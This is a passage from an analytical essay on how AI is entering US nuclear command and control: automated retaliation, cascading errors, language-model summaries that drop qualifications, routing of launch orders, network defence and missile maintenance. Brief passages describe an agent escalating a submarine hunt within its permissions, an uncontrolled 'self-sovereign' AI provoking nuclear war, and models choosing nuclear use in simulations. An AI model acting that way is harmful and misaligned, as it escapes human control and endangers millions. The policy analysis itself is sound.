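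None of this does much to support an American dead hand. The experiments concern a threat to use nuclear weapons first to protect a conquest, and such a threat is hard to believe when a human controls the weapons. An American threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States is already credible, so automation would add much less. Schwartz and Horowitz think automation might appeal more to a country that lacks secure retaliatory forces and whose leaders fear a decapitating strike.

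Schwartz and Horowitz oppose automating nuclear use, writing that their findings do "not at all suggest" that states should do it, given the danger of accidental war and the ethical objections. They advise NATO countries to avoid automation, strengthen their ability to retaliate after an attack and rehearse how they would respond if Russia made an automated threat. They also favour a binding international ban on automated launch, but concede that verifying it might be impossible. Horowitz is a former Pentagon official, and the Air Force's research office helped to fund the work.

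## The case that AI advice is itself a risk

Some critics of AI in nuclear command accept the official promise that a person will make the final decision, but object that the president could still make it on bad advice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, calls the idea of giving ChatGPT the launch codes a misleading caricature. He asks readers to imagine software that takes in satellite and radar data and gives the president a confident recommendation, with no people involved in between. The president must still approve the recommendation, so a human is in the loop, but the president knows only what the software has supplied.

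Shanahan made the fullest version of this argument in September 2025, six years after he had hesitated at Georgetown over AI in nuclear command. He thought automated launch was a well-understood danger and fairly easy to prohibit. He was more worried that AI would create "false confidence" in the information that reaches leaders. This could come from errors that spread between linked systems, AI in conventional intelligence tools, language models used in written assessments, and software agents that act by themselves. He did not want to stop the military from adopting AI, and he expected it to be highly valuable in warhead design and weapon safety.

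### Errors that spread between systems

Shanahan warned that a small error in one model could have large effects when models feed one another. Suppose translation software translates "exercise" as "operation" in an intercepted Russian message. A second program treats the message as a sign of higher readiness, and a third responds by pointing more satellites at the base. The extra images show more vehicles than last week's, mainly because there are more images, and the readiness estimate rises again. An officer sees an intercept, an estimate and a set of photographs that all seem to agree, although all three result from one mistranslated word.

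An enemy could also start such a chain on purpose. Shanahan mentions faked recordings of leaders and disinformation written by language models to distort the indicators that warning staff monitor. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025) likewise lists AI-enabled attacks on the people responsible for nuclear security among the new weaknesses of nuclear forces.

Lin's example is a false alarm in November 1979, which occurred after somebody loaded a training tape into a working US warning computer. Lin thinks an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for an attack, because a realistic tape contains everything a real attack would show. Somebody had to look beyond the data to recognize the error. But the likelihood of an AI making that mistake depends on where it gets its data. A system with its own links to the satellites and radars might have detected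 that none of them was reporting a launch.

Supporters reply that people also make mistakes, especially when they are tired. An exhausted translator could have made the same mistake with the Russian message. Shanahan largely agrees with them. In a footnote, he says he is equally wary of people who dismiss a machine's output in favour of gut instinct, which could be just as disastrous in a nuclear crisis.

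But replacing several people with one model makes shared mistakes more likely. If three analysts each miss one warning sign in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same sign only once in 1,000 cases, but if all three rely on a model that misses one in ten, they will all miss it once in ten. The true gap is smaller because real analysts read the same reports and may defer to the same boss, so their mistakes are not fully independent. The reply about human error is a good answer to anyone who rejects AI merely because it makes mistakes, but it does not address the risk that one mistake will appear in several places and look like confirmation.

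Testing helps with part of this problem, because engineers can measure how often translation software gets a word wrong and fix it. Tracing the remaining errors from one system to another is much harder. Two hundred systems form 19,900 possible pairs. Most pairs never exchange data, but an error can pass through a chain of more than two systems. Shanahan says no existing simulation captures the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis, and he considers exercises and wargames essential but insufficient.

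### AI outside the nuclear system

Strict rules inside NC3 would not cover the conventional sensors, intelligence systems and planning tools around it. Shanahan gives the example of Project Maven, which he used to run. The Pentagon programme began in 2017 and uses computer vision to find objects in imagery.

In a hypothetical case, a model of this kind counts Chinese mobile missile launchers for commanders planning a conventional campaign. One week the count goes from 15 to 40. An analyst copies the figure into a briefing, and the STRATCOM commander later cites it when telling the president that China may be preparing to use nuclear weapons. Every nuclear system has worked properly and a human has made every decision, but nobody in the room knows that software produced the count, or that an update the week before had made the software more sensitive.

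In 2024, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought both opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they said that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continued on some, such as cyber security for NC3. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. They also considered China's 2024 agreement on human control a valuable first step that they had recommended.

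Their assessment is reassuring about AI inside nuclear systems but not about Shanahan's indirect route. He expected the hidden influence to come from AI used in intelligence and planning. In 2025 he called AI's spread into systems next to the nuclear ones "all but certain," and Scharre and Depp described the Pentagon adopting it for such work. None of them cites a case in which AI has distorted nuclear advice, so the danger remains a plausible inference.

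Cotton would presumably answer that refusing AI leaves data unread. Some arms control advocates also see the benefit of using it. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, accepts that AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. Cotton's argument is strong against removing AI from intelligence altogether, since a ban broad enough to cover the launcher count would also leave many images unexamined. Shanahan, however, wants the Pentagon to map how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions, from the most likely effects to the most dangerous, and to share the results with senior civilian and military leaders. He never asked for a ban, and the Pentagon could do this mapping without switching off any system.

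### Language models in written assessments

Shanahan thinks language models pose a more immediate risk than their distance from nuclear weapons suggests. By September 2025, government agencies were already trying out language models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude. A model could create danger simply by dropping a qualification. For example, an intelligence report might say that a source of unknown reliability had heard that warheads might have left a storage site. A model summarising 60 such reports might write that the warheads have left, and a planner who reads only the summary would then draft options for an imminent attack.

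To address this, he says leaders should at a minimum require explicit disclosure of any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. The planner would then know to look up the original report, and a general could ask who had checked the summary. Such a rule would take little effort, and it does not require anyone to be able to explain how the model works.

Labelling AI-generated material has some practical difficulties. The summary may have first appeared in a report that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, so the label would have to be kept every time someone copied or shortened the text. Shanahan recognises that such material can reach nuclear planners without attribution. Labels could also end up on everything. Lin points out that nuclear staff almost certainly use word processors that complete words for them, which is technically a use of AI.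 If every document carried the same warning, readers would soon ignore it. A more useful label would state what the model did and whether a person had compared the result with its sources.

Disclosure would also do more good before a crisis than during one. A president with ten minutes cannot send for 60 reports, and Shanahan similarly notes that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. The analysts and planners who work on the options months earlier do have time to act on a label.

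Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, said that developments over the past year had only made the risks worse, though supporters could say that the models have improved a great deal since he called them too brittle for this work. He added "epistemic capture" to the familiar problem of automation bias, and called the new risk more insidious. The phrase suggests a staff whose whole picture of events comes from the models, leaving them with nothing to check it against. Better models produce fewer bad summaries, but fewer people probably go back to the originals as a result, so the errors that remain may be harder to catch.

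### Agents that act by themselves

An AI agent could make a crisis worse without misleading anyone on its own side. Suppose a commander assigns one to track Russian submarines and lets it direct aircraft and underwater sensors. When it loses track of two submarines, it sends everything available to look for them. Officers in Moscow see a sudden hunt for the weapons they rely on for retaliation and wonder whether an attack is coming. The agent has stayed within its permissions, and nobody has decided to frighten Russia.

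Shanahan wants people to set clear limits on agents before they are used in nuclear command, if they can be used safely there at all. In the submarine example, a rule against touching nuclear systems would not have stopped the search, because aircraft and sonar are conventional equipment. A limit that did would have to account for how the search looks to Russia, which is hard to write as an instruction.

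Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, goes further and considers an AI system that no government controls. In a "catalytic" war, a third party deliberately draws two nuclear powers into a conflict or worsens an existing crisis. Strategists have usually imagined a small state or a terrorist group in that role, and Panda suggests that an autonomous AI could play it. He wrote after a summer of AI mishaps but presented the idea as speculative.

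Human approval is a better safeguard for an agent the military controls than for a biased briefing. If the agent needed an officer's approval before moving an aircraft, the officer could ask why half the fleet was heading for one patch of sea. Waiting for approval would slow the agent down, though, and speed is much of the reason for using one. An officer who received 200 requests a day might also start approving them without reading them.

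### Sorting lower-risk uses from higher-risk ones

Lin wants officials to judge AI one use at a time, and sets out five principles for doing so:

1. Humans remain the most important part of nuclear command, and governments should say what the human is supposed to do.
2. The risk of an AI system depends on the nuclear forces it serves.
3. Countries are unlikely to agree on limits for nuclear AI, because they could not verify them.
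4. Each country can still reduce the risk from its own systems by restraining itself.
5. In some settings AI can strengthen human control.

The principle about forces matters because a false warning is most dangerous to a country that feels it must launch its silo-based missiles before they are destroyed. Without those missiles, a software error that caused a false warning would matter much less, though Lin takes no position on whether to scrap them. He suggests that AI could strengthen human control by flagging possible problems in the records of people who work with nuclear weapons, for a person to review. AI could also help confirm someone's identity at a secure site from the way they walk.

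For a country's own systems, Lin offers six signs that a use is less risky. He does not score particular projects, but applied to three possible uses his criteria would give roughly these answers:

| Sign of lower risk | Predicting when a bomber part will fail | Planning a cruise missile's route in peacetime | Predicting in wartime how an enemy leader will react to a strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
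| Mistakes have small consequences | Usually | Not always | No |
| Companies already do something similar | Yes | Partly | Hardly |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Yes | Only in a slow crisis |
| There is a clear right answer to check against | Yes | Partly, through simulation and test flights | No |
| Work can continue if the AI fails | Yes | Yes | Yes, if staff keep making their own estimates |
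| Someone can prevent the worst result of a failure | Yes | Yes, before anyone uses the plan | Not once the strike has happened |

Lin says that a use is more likely to make sense the more of these signs it has, though he admits that they measure different things and do not add up to a single score. The method could go wrong if a programme office pointed to four of the six signs when the two missing ones were small consequences and a clear right answer. For nuclear advice, those two deserve much more weight than whether a company sells something similar.

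By these criteria, testing is a convincing reply to the critics on part failures, which leave plenty of records, but not on judgements about intent, which Lin considers inherently risky and poorly suited to AI.

### Forecasting an enemy's reaction

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, recommends AI for almost exactly the use in the table's last column. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters 2026), first published in RealClear Defense, he agrees that people must still decide whether to use nuclear weapons and choose the targets. But he wants the Pentagon to use AI, including language models, to estimate how an adversary would respond to American actions.

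His example is a conventional attack that destroys a Chinese naval base on Hainan island. Planners would give a model profiles of Chinese leaders, China's assumed aims, the forces on each side and each side's stakes. The model might then give a 68 per cent chance that China would launch large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance that it would do nothing, a 10 per cent chance that it would destroy the base in Guam with a nuclear weapon, and a 2 per cent chance that it would strike Hawaii with one. If China had already used a nuclear weapon, a commander could ask the model which American response was most likely to end the war. The forecast would be a "single input" among others.

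Peters's best argument is that planners have to make these predictions anyway. A general who advises striking Hainan has already guessed what China will do, perhaps without saying so. A model would at least make the assumptions explicit and show a nuclear response as a possibility. If AI can predict such reactions better than people can, Peters concludes, it is "irresponsible not to use" it.

Nobody can tell whether that condition holds for nuclear responses. A tester would need around 200 comparable cases to find out whether a 10 per cent forecast should have been 5 per cent, and none has ever occurred. Testers could check a model's forecasts of smaller moves, such as whether China will send ships after a diplomatic visit, but success there would be weak evidence about a nuclear decision. Human predictions have the same problem, so the lack of evidence does not show that generals are better,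 but it does mean that the percentages look far more precise than they are. Peters also cites a study in which AI used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated conflicts, which is a reason to doubt that a language model would imitate Chinese leaders well.

How the staff present the numbers matters too. They could accurately summarize the same forecast by telling the president that conventional retaliation was the most likely result, or that there was roughly a one-in-eight chance of a nuclear attack on American territory.

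A more modest method is easier to defend. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes running language models through future US–China crises hundreds of times under different conditions. The author says the goal is exploration, not prediction. If 30 of 300 runs end in nuclear use, the 10 per cent reflects the model and its instructions, not the leadership in Beijing. But one of those 30 runs might contain a sequence of events that planners had not considered, and they could judge for themselves whether it was believable.

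Peters quotes Shanahan's warning about launch decisions, and the two disagree less than their titles suggest. Shanahan says to treat generative AI's answers about nuclear use with great caution, but he also expects experts and machines to work together. A commander who had ordered a forecast would know that it came from a model, which addresses much of the concern about hidden influence. The president would also need to know, which Peters does not discuss. His proposal also leaves the problem of false confidence largely unsolved, because people can know that a number came from a model without knowing whether it is right.

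### Proposals for checking the advice

Disclosure helps officials know when to be suspicious, but someone still has to test how the software and its users behave. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a standard assessment with three parts. Testers would measure how often a model invents content, using data similar to what it would process in service, some of it highly sensitive. They would observe operators using it while tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also simulate attacks to test how well the software and its operators handle them.

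The trials with tired operators are the most useful of these because they test the claim that a human will catch the machine's mistakes. An examiner could plant one false summary among 50 and record how many crews noticed it at four in the morning. If most crews missed it, STRATCOM would know its human check was not working, however accurate the model was.

The proposed framework covers NC3 and the maintenance of the warhead stockpile, so it would miss the conventional launcher count that ends up in a president's briefing. Shanahan's plan would fill this gap by studying the neighbouring systems as well as NC3. He wants military and intelligence leaders to start detailed studies now, with help from companies and universities, and to keep updating them as AI changes. He accepts that the studies might lead to outright prohibitions. The studies would be slow and expensive, and might be out of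 date by the time they were finished.

Other groups want every nuclear-armed state to do similar work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for new reviews of nuclear safeguards that take AI into account. The European Leadership Network plans to produce specific options for reducing the risks through its *Firebreaks* project, run jointly with the Arms Control Association and a Berkeley research group. In November 2026 Arms Control Today, the journal that had published Shanahan's article, carried two features on the subject. One was the Arms Control Association article calling for agreements that put human control into practice.

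Lin's doubts about verification are a serious objection to any deal in which one side gives up a military advantage, since satellites can photograph a missile silo but not the code on a computer. They are a much weaker objection to disclosure rules and trials with tired crews. A government would gain from both even if its rivals did nothing, because they make its own leaders less likely to act on a false report.

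## What the plans would have AI do

Officials have publicly named six uses for AI in or around nuclear command, and none would have software decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. The public evidence of actual work is strongest for defending networks and maintaining equipment, and weakest for the uses closest to the president, such as drafting strike options.

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it | Public status |
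| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning and surveillance | Satellite, radar and intelligence data | Labelled objects, flagged images or patterns | Warning staff and analysts | Older automation in service; machine learning in experiments |
| Force status and options | Readiness reports, targets, the president's aims | A list of available forces; draft options | Planners and the STRATCOM commander | In development in 2024, according to Cotton |
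| Message routing | The condition of each communications link | A route for the order | The network, perhaps with an operator's approval | An idea |
| Intrusion detection | Records of network traffic | Alerts, and perhaps automatic blocks | Network defenders | A funded pilot; machine learning apparently in use |
| Predictive maintenance | Fault and repair histories | Forecasts of failures | Maintenance crews and parts buyers | An idea for NC3; further along for one conventional bomber |
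| Minuteman III records | Drawings and maintenance data from about 60 systems | One searchable display | Engineers and maintainers | Market research |

### Detect: warning and surveillance

Computers have filtered American warning data since the 1950s. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the practice to the SAGE air defence network, which used large computers to process radar data and track aircraft. Later radars automatically removed clutter to pick out possible missiles, and by the 1970s satellites could recognise a missile's exhaust by its infrared signature. Machine learning would extend this work to harder cases, such as telling a missile from space debris or reflected sunlight.

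A model of this kind would label each object in satellite and radar readings, and warning staff would use the labels to judge whether an attack was under way. Hays reports that the military is already exploring the idea, and that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. The agency develops missile defences, so its experiments do not show that the nuclear warning system uses machine learning. Mistaking debris for a warhead wastes an interceptor in missile defence, but could lead a warning centre to tell the president that an attack has begun.

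Officials have talked more about the volume of data than about identifying missiles. Major General Ty Neuman, director of plans and requirements at Air Force Global Strike Command, spoke on a panel at the Air & Space Forces Association's 2025 Warfare Symposium. He said AI had to be part of the next NC3 system because there would be so much data to process, and he called speed "probably the most critical thing," according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025).

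Hays ranks resilience above speed. He worries that faster processing could lead staff to skip the second sensor that is supposed to confirm the first, and compares the danger to the American cruiser USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Whether speed is dangerous depends on how the staff use it. Suppose a model labels an object as a missile 40 seconds before a radar can see it. If the staff brief the president immediately based on the label alone, they give up the radar check. They could instead use the time to alert the radar crew and look for faults in the satellite, which would make the check more reliable.

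Surveillance is slower work, such as searching images of missile bases for unusual activity. Cotton wanted AI to help with this, and Correll hoped it would also find patterns people had missed. In both cases the output goes to an analyst, and the most likely failure would be an omission, such as a launcher the model did not flag. Neither commander has publicly named a system that does this for STRATCOM.

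### Decide: force status and strike options

Keeping track of American forces is harder than it sounds because the facts change quickly. In April 2026 General Stephen Davis, the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, reported that only 53 per cent of B-52 bombers were available, a ten-year high. Davis (2026) told the Senate in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* that crews had recently taken parts from six aircraft to support a single task. A bomber that is ready in the morning could lose a part to another bomber by the afternoon, and software working from the morning's list would assign a target to an aircraft that could not take off. In peacetime a planner could catch the mistake by phoning the base.

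Bases might not respond after a nuclear attack. Hays suggests that AI could then combine satellite and radar data with intercepted signals to estimate which American forces had survived. A president would need to know this to decide whether to keep fighting. But missile submarines avoid transmitting so that nobody can find them, so a silent submarine may be either safe or sunk. There is no real data from a nuclear war for training a model to tell the difference. If an estimate wrongly counted half the submarines as lost, a president might use the rest for fear of losing them too.

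AI could help plan options in several ways. The simplest is to produce a feasible plan, which matches available weapons to targets and sets routes and timing. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* describes a more ambitious tool that would estimate the military effect and civilian harm of a custom plan. A president who wanted to spare certain targets, or add others, could see the likely consequences of each change. Hays goes further and imagines a wargame, run in near real time, that would simulate how an adversary might respond and reveal options the staff had overlooked.

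The products would fail in different ways, and some errors would be harder to find than others. A supposedly feasible plan might send two aircraft through the same airspace at the same time, which another program or a careful planner could detect. A casualty estimate might use night-time population figures for a midday strike, when thousands of commuters would be in the target area. The number would look reasonable, so someone would have to check its source to find the mistake. A simulated enemy reaction is even harder to check because nobody knows how the enemy would react, as Peters's proposal for forecasting Chinese responses showed.

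The closest thing to a named programme is the Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System. Davis describes it as an upgrade to command and control software that merges older mission-planning systems into one tool that several users can work on together in real time. He does not say that it uses AI, though a later AI tool could use the data it brings together. The system is therefore evidence that the Air Force is modernising planning, but not that software will draft the president's options.

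Cotton's remark in October 2024 that STRATCOM was developing "AI-enabled" decision-support tools remains the best evidence for that. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* also lists "intelligent decision-support tools" among its aims, but it covers the whole department. Neither names a nuclear planning tool, so the public cannot tell whether STRATCOM's tools track bombers, estimate casualties or do something else.

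### Direct: choosing a route for the order

Neuman's most specific proposal was to have AI find the "fastest and most secure pathway" for the president's order to travel from the national command authority to a "shooter," meaning the crew of a bomber, missile or submarine. He said a human operator could not do this because signals would be going in 100 different directions and some of the paths might be compromised.

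General Hyten had described a similar goal six years earlier, in February 2019, when he told senators that he would like a "nearly infinite" number of message pathways so that an enemy could never work out which one a message was using, according to Exchange Monitor's *STRATCOM Seeking Aid From Industry to Protect Next NC3 System*. Software would have to choose among that many paths, but it need not be AI, since ordinary internet routers choose paths by following written rules. Machine learning might help by estimating whether an enemy has tampered with a link that still appears to work.

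Neuman did not describe a design, but a system of the kind he wanted could work like this:

1. The president chooses an option and uses the codes to prove their identity.
2. Officers turn the decision into a coded message and approve it for sending.
3. The routing software receives the sealed message, a list of destinations and the latest report on each link. It does not need to read the order.
4. The software estimates how long each route would take and how likely the message is to get through.
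5. The software sends the message by the route or routes that score best.
6. The crew checks the codes in the message and carries out the order. A message without valid codes fails this check, whichever way it travelled.

AI operates only in steps 3 to 5, after the president has decided and before the crew acts. If the software never holds the codes, it cannot create a launch order. But it can still affect whether the president's decision is carried out.

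Suppose a message can reach a bomber crew by three routes. A satellite link takes two seconds and has a 70 per cent chance of getting the message through. A relay aircraft takes 20 seconds and has a 90 per cent chance, and a low-frequency radio takes 90 seconds and has a 95 per cent chance. The satellite is fastest but the radio is most reliable, so no single route is "fastest and most secure". Somebody has to decide beforehand how much delay to accept for a given gain in reliability.

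Sending the message by all three routes would be better than using only one. If the links fail independently, all three would fail together only about once in 670 attempts, whereas the satellite alone would fail three times in ten. NC3 already relies on layers of redundant links for this reason. But an enemy listening on a compromised link might notice that an order was being sent, even if they couldn't read it. A cautious design would let the software put the routes in order or add new ones, but not drop a route that officers had marked as essential.

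The most obvious failure is that the software wrongly classifies a good link as compromised, so an order arrives late or not at all. A less obvious failure can occur when a second order reverses the first. Suppose the president orders bombers to attack and recalls them ten minutes later. By then the software has flagged the satellite link as possibly compromised, so it sends the recall by a slower route, and one crew receives it after releasing its weapons. The software did not decide to attack, but its choice of route kept the recall from reaching that crew in time.

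Neuman insisted on a human in the loop. He argued that AI is only as good as its data, and that if the data were corrupted, nobody could tell whether the output was right. He said the person's job was to make sure that the data being transmitted was "exactly right." The person would therefore check the content of the message but not the route, which Neuman had just said a person would be unable to judge. An operator who had to approve the software's choice of route would see the same link reports, and if an enemy had falsified them, the operator would probably approve the wrong route too. The check would be more useful if the operator had separate evidence, such as a reply from the crew over another link.

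Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's senior staff officer for nuclear matters, gave the panel's broadest assurance. He said that a human, the president, would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and that listeners need not worry. Neuman's routing idea is compatible with that promise because it does not affect the president's decision. It fits less easily with the 2022 human-control pledge, which also covers every action critical to "executing" the decision. Getting the order to the crew is clearly such an action. STRATCOM could argue that an officer's approval to send the message satisfies the pledge, but on a strict reading, a person must also approve the route.

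Neuman presented all this as something he envisaged, not as a programme. Hays likewise writes only that AI "could" detect disruptions and reroute messages faster than people can. Davis told the Senate in 2026 that his command was developing a digital communications network that does not depend on satellites, which would give routing software more possible paths, but he did not say that AI would select among them.

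### Network defence

Software that detects intruders has progressed further than anything else officials have proposed for NC3 itself. Scharre and Depp gave it as their example of continuing progress in June 2026. The software would learn from records of network traffic what normal traffic looks like and alert defenders to anything unusual. For example, it might flag a maintenance computer contacting a message server at three in the morning for the first time.

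Old equipment has to produce such records before software can analyse them, and getting it to do so seems to be the main purpose of the Cyber Instrumentation Pilot, which Congress ordered and STRATCOM leads. In his March 2025 statement, Cotton described the pilot as a standard approach to NC3 cyber security that would work with any make of hardware and with other analytic tools, at individual sites or across the whole enterprise. He mentioned it alongside a call for "tailored incorporation" of AI and machine learning in this area but did not say that the pilot itself used AI, so it probably supplies data that machine learning could use later or is starting to use now.

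The instruments may eventually be installed on very sensitive equipment. Cotton also thanked Congress for supporting a "cyber-instrumented" conferencing system for national leaders, the kind of system on which a president would hear about an attack. Sensors on that network could detect an enemy listening to the conference or trying to disrupt it. They would also put security software on a network involved in the president's decision, although the software would not advise on nuclear weapons.

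A year later Davis said that his command was "leveraging advanced analytics and machine learning" to spot intruders and to protect its networks from denial-of-service attacks, in which an enemy floods a network to make it unusable. His wording suggests that the command already uses machine learning for this, but he began the sentence by saying that the command is "transforming," so the system may be only partly in place. This is still the clearest recent statement by a serving commander that machine learning is protecting nuclear command networks.

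A false alarm could do as much harm as a missed intruder if the software can act on it. Software that has learned from five quiet years of traffic could mistake the start of a crisis for an attack on the network, because message volumes jump, backup links come on and officers log in from places they have never used before. If it only alerts a defender, that person can explain the change, but if it automatically disconnects the site with the most unusual activity, it could cut off a launch control centre or a general who is advising the president.

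Neither Cotton nor Davis said which arrangement they wanted. Cotton wrote of "timely response," and Davis promised that a human would always control the critical decisions but did not say whether disconnecting a site was one of them. Hays notes that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is developing software agents that defend networks by themselves. An attack that spreads in seconds is a good reason to want such an agent. The danger would be smaller if the software could isolate ordinary office computers by itself but needed a person's approval before cutting a link that carried warnings or orders.

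Network defence is nevertheless one of the better uses of AI in NC3. The networks run every day, so they produce plenty of data on normal operation. Testers can also hire skilled hackers to attack a copy of the network and count how many intrusions the software catches. They can simulate the surge of traffic that a crisis would bring far more convincingly than they can simulate an enemy leader's intentions.

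### Predicting failures

At the 2025 panel, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force's Space Systems Command proposed using AI to find trends in historical data on military communications systems. Maintenance crews could then repair equipment before it failed, and managers could plan upgrades with less risk of an unexpected interruption. Rose, who was deputy director for military communications and navigation, also thought trends in cybersecurity data could help decision-makers. She acknowledged that AI in NC3 brought risks and said testing, validation and oversight could reduce them.

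In 2010, a squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming had communications disrupted between its five launch control centres and its 50 Minuteman missiles. The centres regularly query each missile electronically to check its condition, and the queries got out of step and blocked one another. Crews took about 45 minutes to diagnose and isolate the problem, and early evidence suggested that a mechanical part had failed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

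A model might have prevented the disruption if the part had shown signs of wear and somebody had recorded them. If the part had failed without warning, the model could not have predicted the failure, although software might have helped the crews find the cause in less than 45 minutes. Predictive maintenance works best on parts that wear out gradually and in large numbers, and is much less useful for a rare fault when the Air Force has only a few copies of the system.

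False alarms in Minuteman III maintenance can do harm because replacing good parts uses up spares that are hard to get. Davis reported 410 current risks from ageing components, along with disappearing manufacturers and long waits for parts. If a model wrongly flags ten sound components for replacement and the Air Force has only 12 spares, a real failure the next month may leave a missile out of service. The opposite mistake, a forecast that a worn part will last another year, could leave several missiles with the same fault, because they share a design and the same model would assess them all. Routine inspections would catch some of these errors if the Air Force did not cut inspections to save money once it had the model.

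The example furthest along in Davis's statement is outside the nuclear force. The Air Force is fielding digital twin technology for the B-1B, a bomber it now uses only for conventional missions, partly to allow predictive maintenance. A digital twin is a computer model of an individual aircraft that engineers update as the aircraft ages. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, names predictive maintenance as one area where AI could make nuclear operations more efficient, and the department-wide Air Force strategy also includes it. Rose said the military "could" use it for its communications systems but did not name a system that already had it.

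### One interface for the Minuteman III

The most detailed public description of an AI project for nuclear forces is of a proposed tool to bring together technical data on the Minuteman III missile. On 24 July 2026 the Air Force asked companies how they would build it. The programme keeps its data in about 60 disconnected systems, ranging from shared networks to local hard drives, and has no central way of managing them. Staff therefore spend many hours on tasks such as working out when a part may need replacing, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026).

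The tool would collect design drawings, maintenance records and other data and show them in a "single, unified interface" in near-real time. An engineer might ask it which missiles contain a certain valve, how old each valve is and whether any manufacturer still makes it. The tool would have to reduce manual work by a "measurable amount," which the Air Force would negotiate with the winning company. The first phase would use controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, and a later phase might add secret data. The notice does not propose using AI to launch or operate the missiles.

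The Air Force has not bought anything yet. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *MMIII Data Aggregation and Visualization Request for Information (RFI)* is market research and commits no money. In August, Breaking Defense reported that responses were due the day its article appeared. The notice now gives a deadline of 8 October 2026, so the Air Force seems to have extended it, perhaps because companies asked for more time or the first answers were disappointing.

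Breaking Defense calls the tool an AI agent, while the official notice describes it as an AI-powered software tool that can answer queries, assess data and display the results. The notice's wording fits the work better. If a program finds a maintenance record and shows it to an engineer, the engineer decides what to do next. An agent with wider access could also order the replacement part or change the record, and a mistake would then be harder to undo. The Air Force could reduce that risk by giving the tool read-only access to the 60 systems.

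Earlier attempts to bring the data together failed because of "a range of challenges," which Breaking Defense's account of the notice does not specify. Language models are good at reading old documents in inconsistent formats, so a new attempt may well do better. But if two of the 60 systems contain different installation dates for the same component, better reading will not show which date is right. A tool that shows only one would hide a disagreement that the engineer used to notice, so it should show both dates and their sources.

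Merging the records also creates a security problem. A spy who breaks into one hard drive today learns about one part of the missile, but the new interface could show a spy which parts are failing across the whole fleet. That summary might be far more sensitive than any of the unclassified records it draws on.

Some of the benefit may not need AI. Davis described the Nuclear Operations Centralized System, an application that a graduate of his command's coding programme wrote to replace many outdated trackers. It saves more than 10,000 working hours a year, and he did not describe it as AI. The Minuteman data is probably messier, but the Air Force should compare any AI tool with a well-organised database as well as with the disorganised records it has now.

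Shortly before the July notice, the Pentagon awarded a $31 million contract to Air, formerly Govini, to support the land-based missile force. The company said it would map the missile industry's suppliers to identify present and future shortages. It is unclear how this work might connect with the proposed tool. The need for both is growing because the Sentinel missile, which will replace the Minuteman III, faces years of delay.

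### Whether the plans put AI into NC3

In September 2025 Shanahan wrote that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision-making procedures. That is hard to reconcile with what serving officers had already said. Neuman, whose job included setting requirements for Global Strike Command, had said earlier that year that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3. Cotton had also testified about opportunities to bring AI into nuclear systems.

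Shanahan quoted other sentences from Cotton's testimony in the same article, so he knew of it. He also predicted that AI would probably enter NC3 systems over the next decade and play a larger part in supporting nuclear decisions, so he is very unlikely to have meant that the subject was closed. His words "directly" and "formal" suggest that he was thinking of AI with an official role in the chain from warning to order, and was not counting software that monitors a network or helps planners.

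Cotton's testimony also doesn't show a decision to adopt AI. He spoke of opportunities to bridge a gap "toward adopting" it, and a "nuclear systems architecture" could include maintenance databases. But he did set a definite aim of using machine learning in NC3 cyber security, and by April 2026 Davis was describing such defences as existing at least in part. Correll said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to STRATCOM's mission, but this adds little because it could refer to office work.

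Hays drew the most useful distinction in January 2026, writing that STRATCOM had begun exploring AI but that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to integrate it into the "critical decision nodes" of NC3. This fits nearly all the evidence. Officers said they intended to put AI into parts of NC3, but nobody had announced a decision to use it in attack assessment, the president's conference or the release of an order. Shanahan's claim is therefore wrong about NC3 as a whole, at least if intrusion detection counts as part of it. It is reasonably accurate about the points where people judge an attack or issue an order, although Neuman's routing idea would bring AI very close to one of them.

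Although there has been no formal decision, AI could still enter nuclear command gradually. If separate offices add it to a network monitor, then a planning tool and then a message router, each project may be too small to require a national decision. Salem, in *STRATCOM*, reported that at the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, Correll listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems, alongside NC3, among the Pentagon's modernisation tasks already in progress.

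### Budgets, contracts and secrecy

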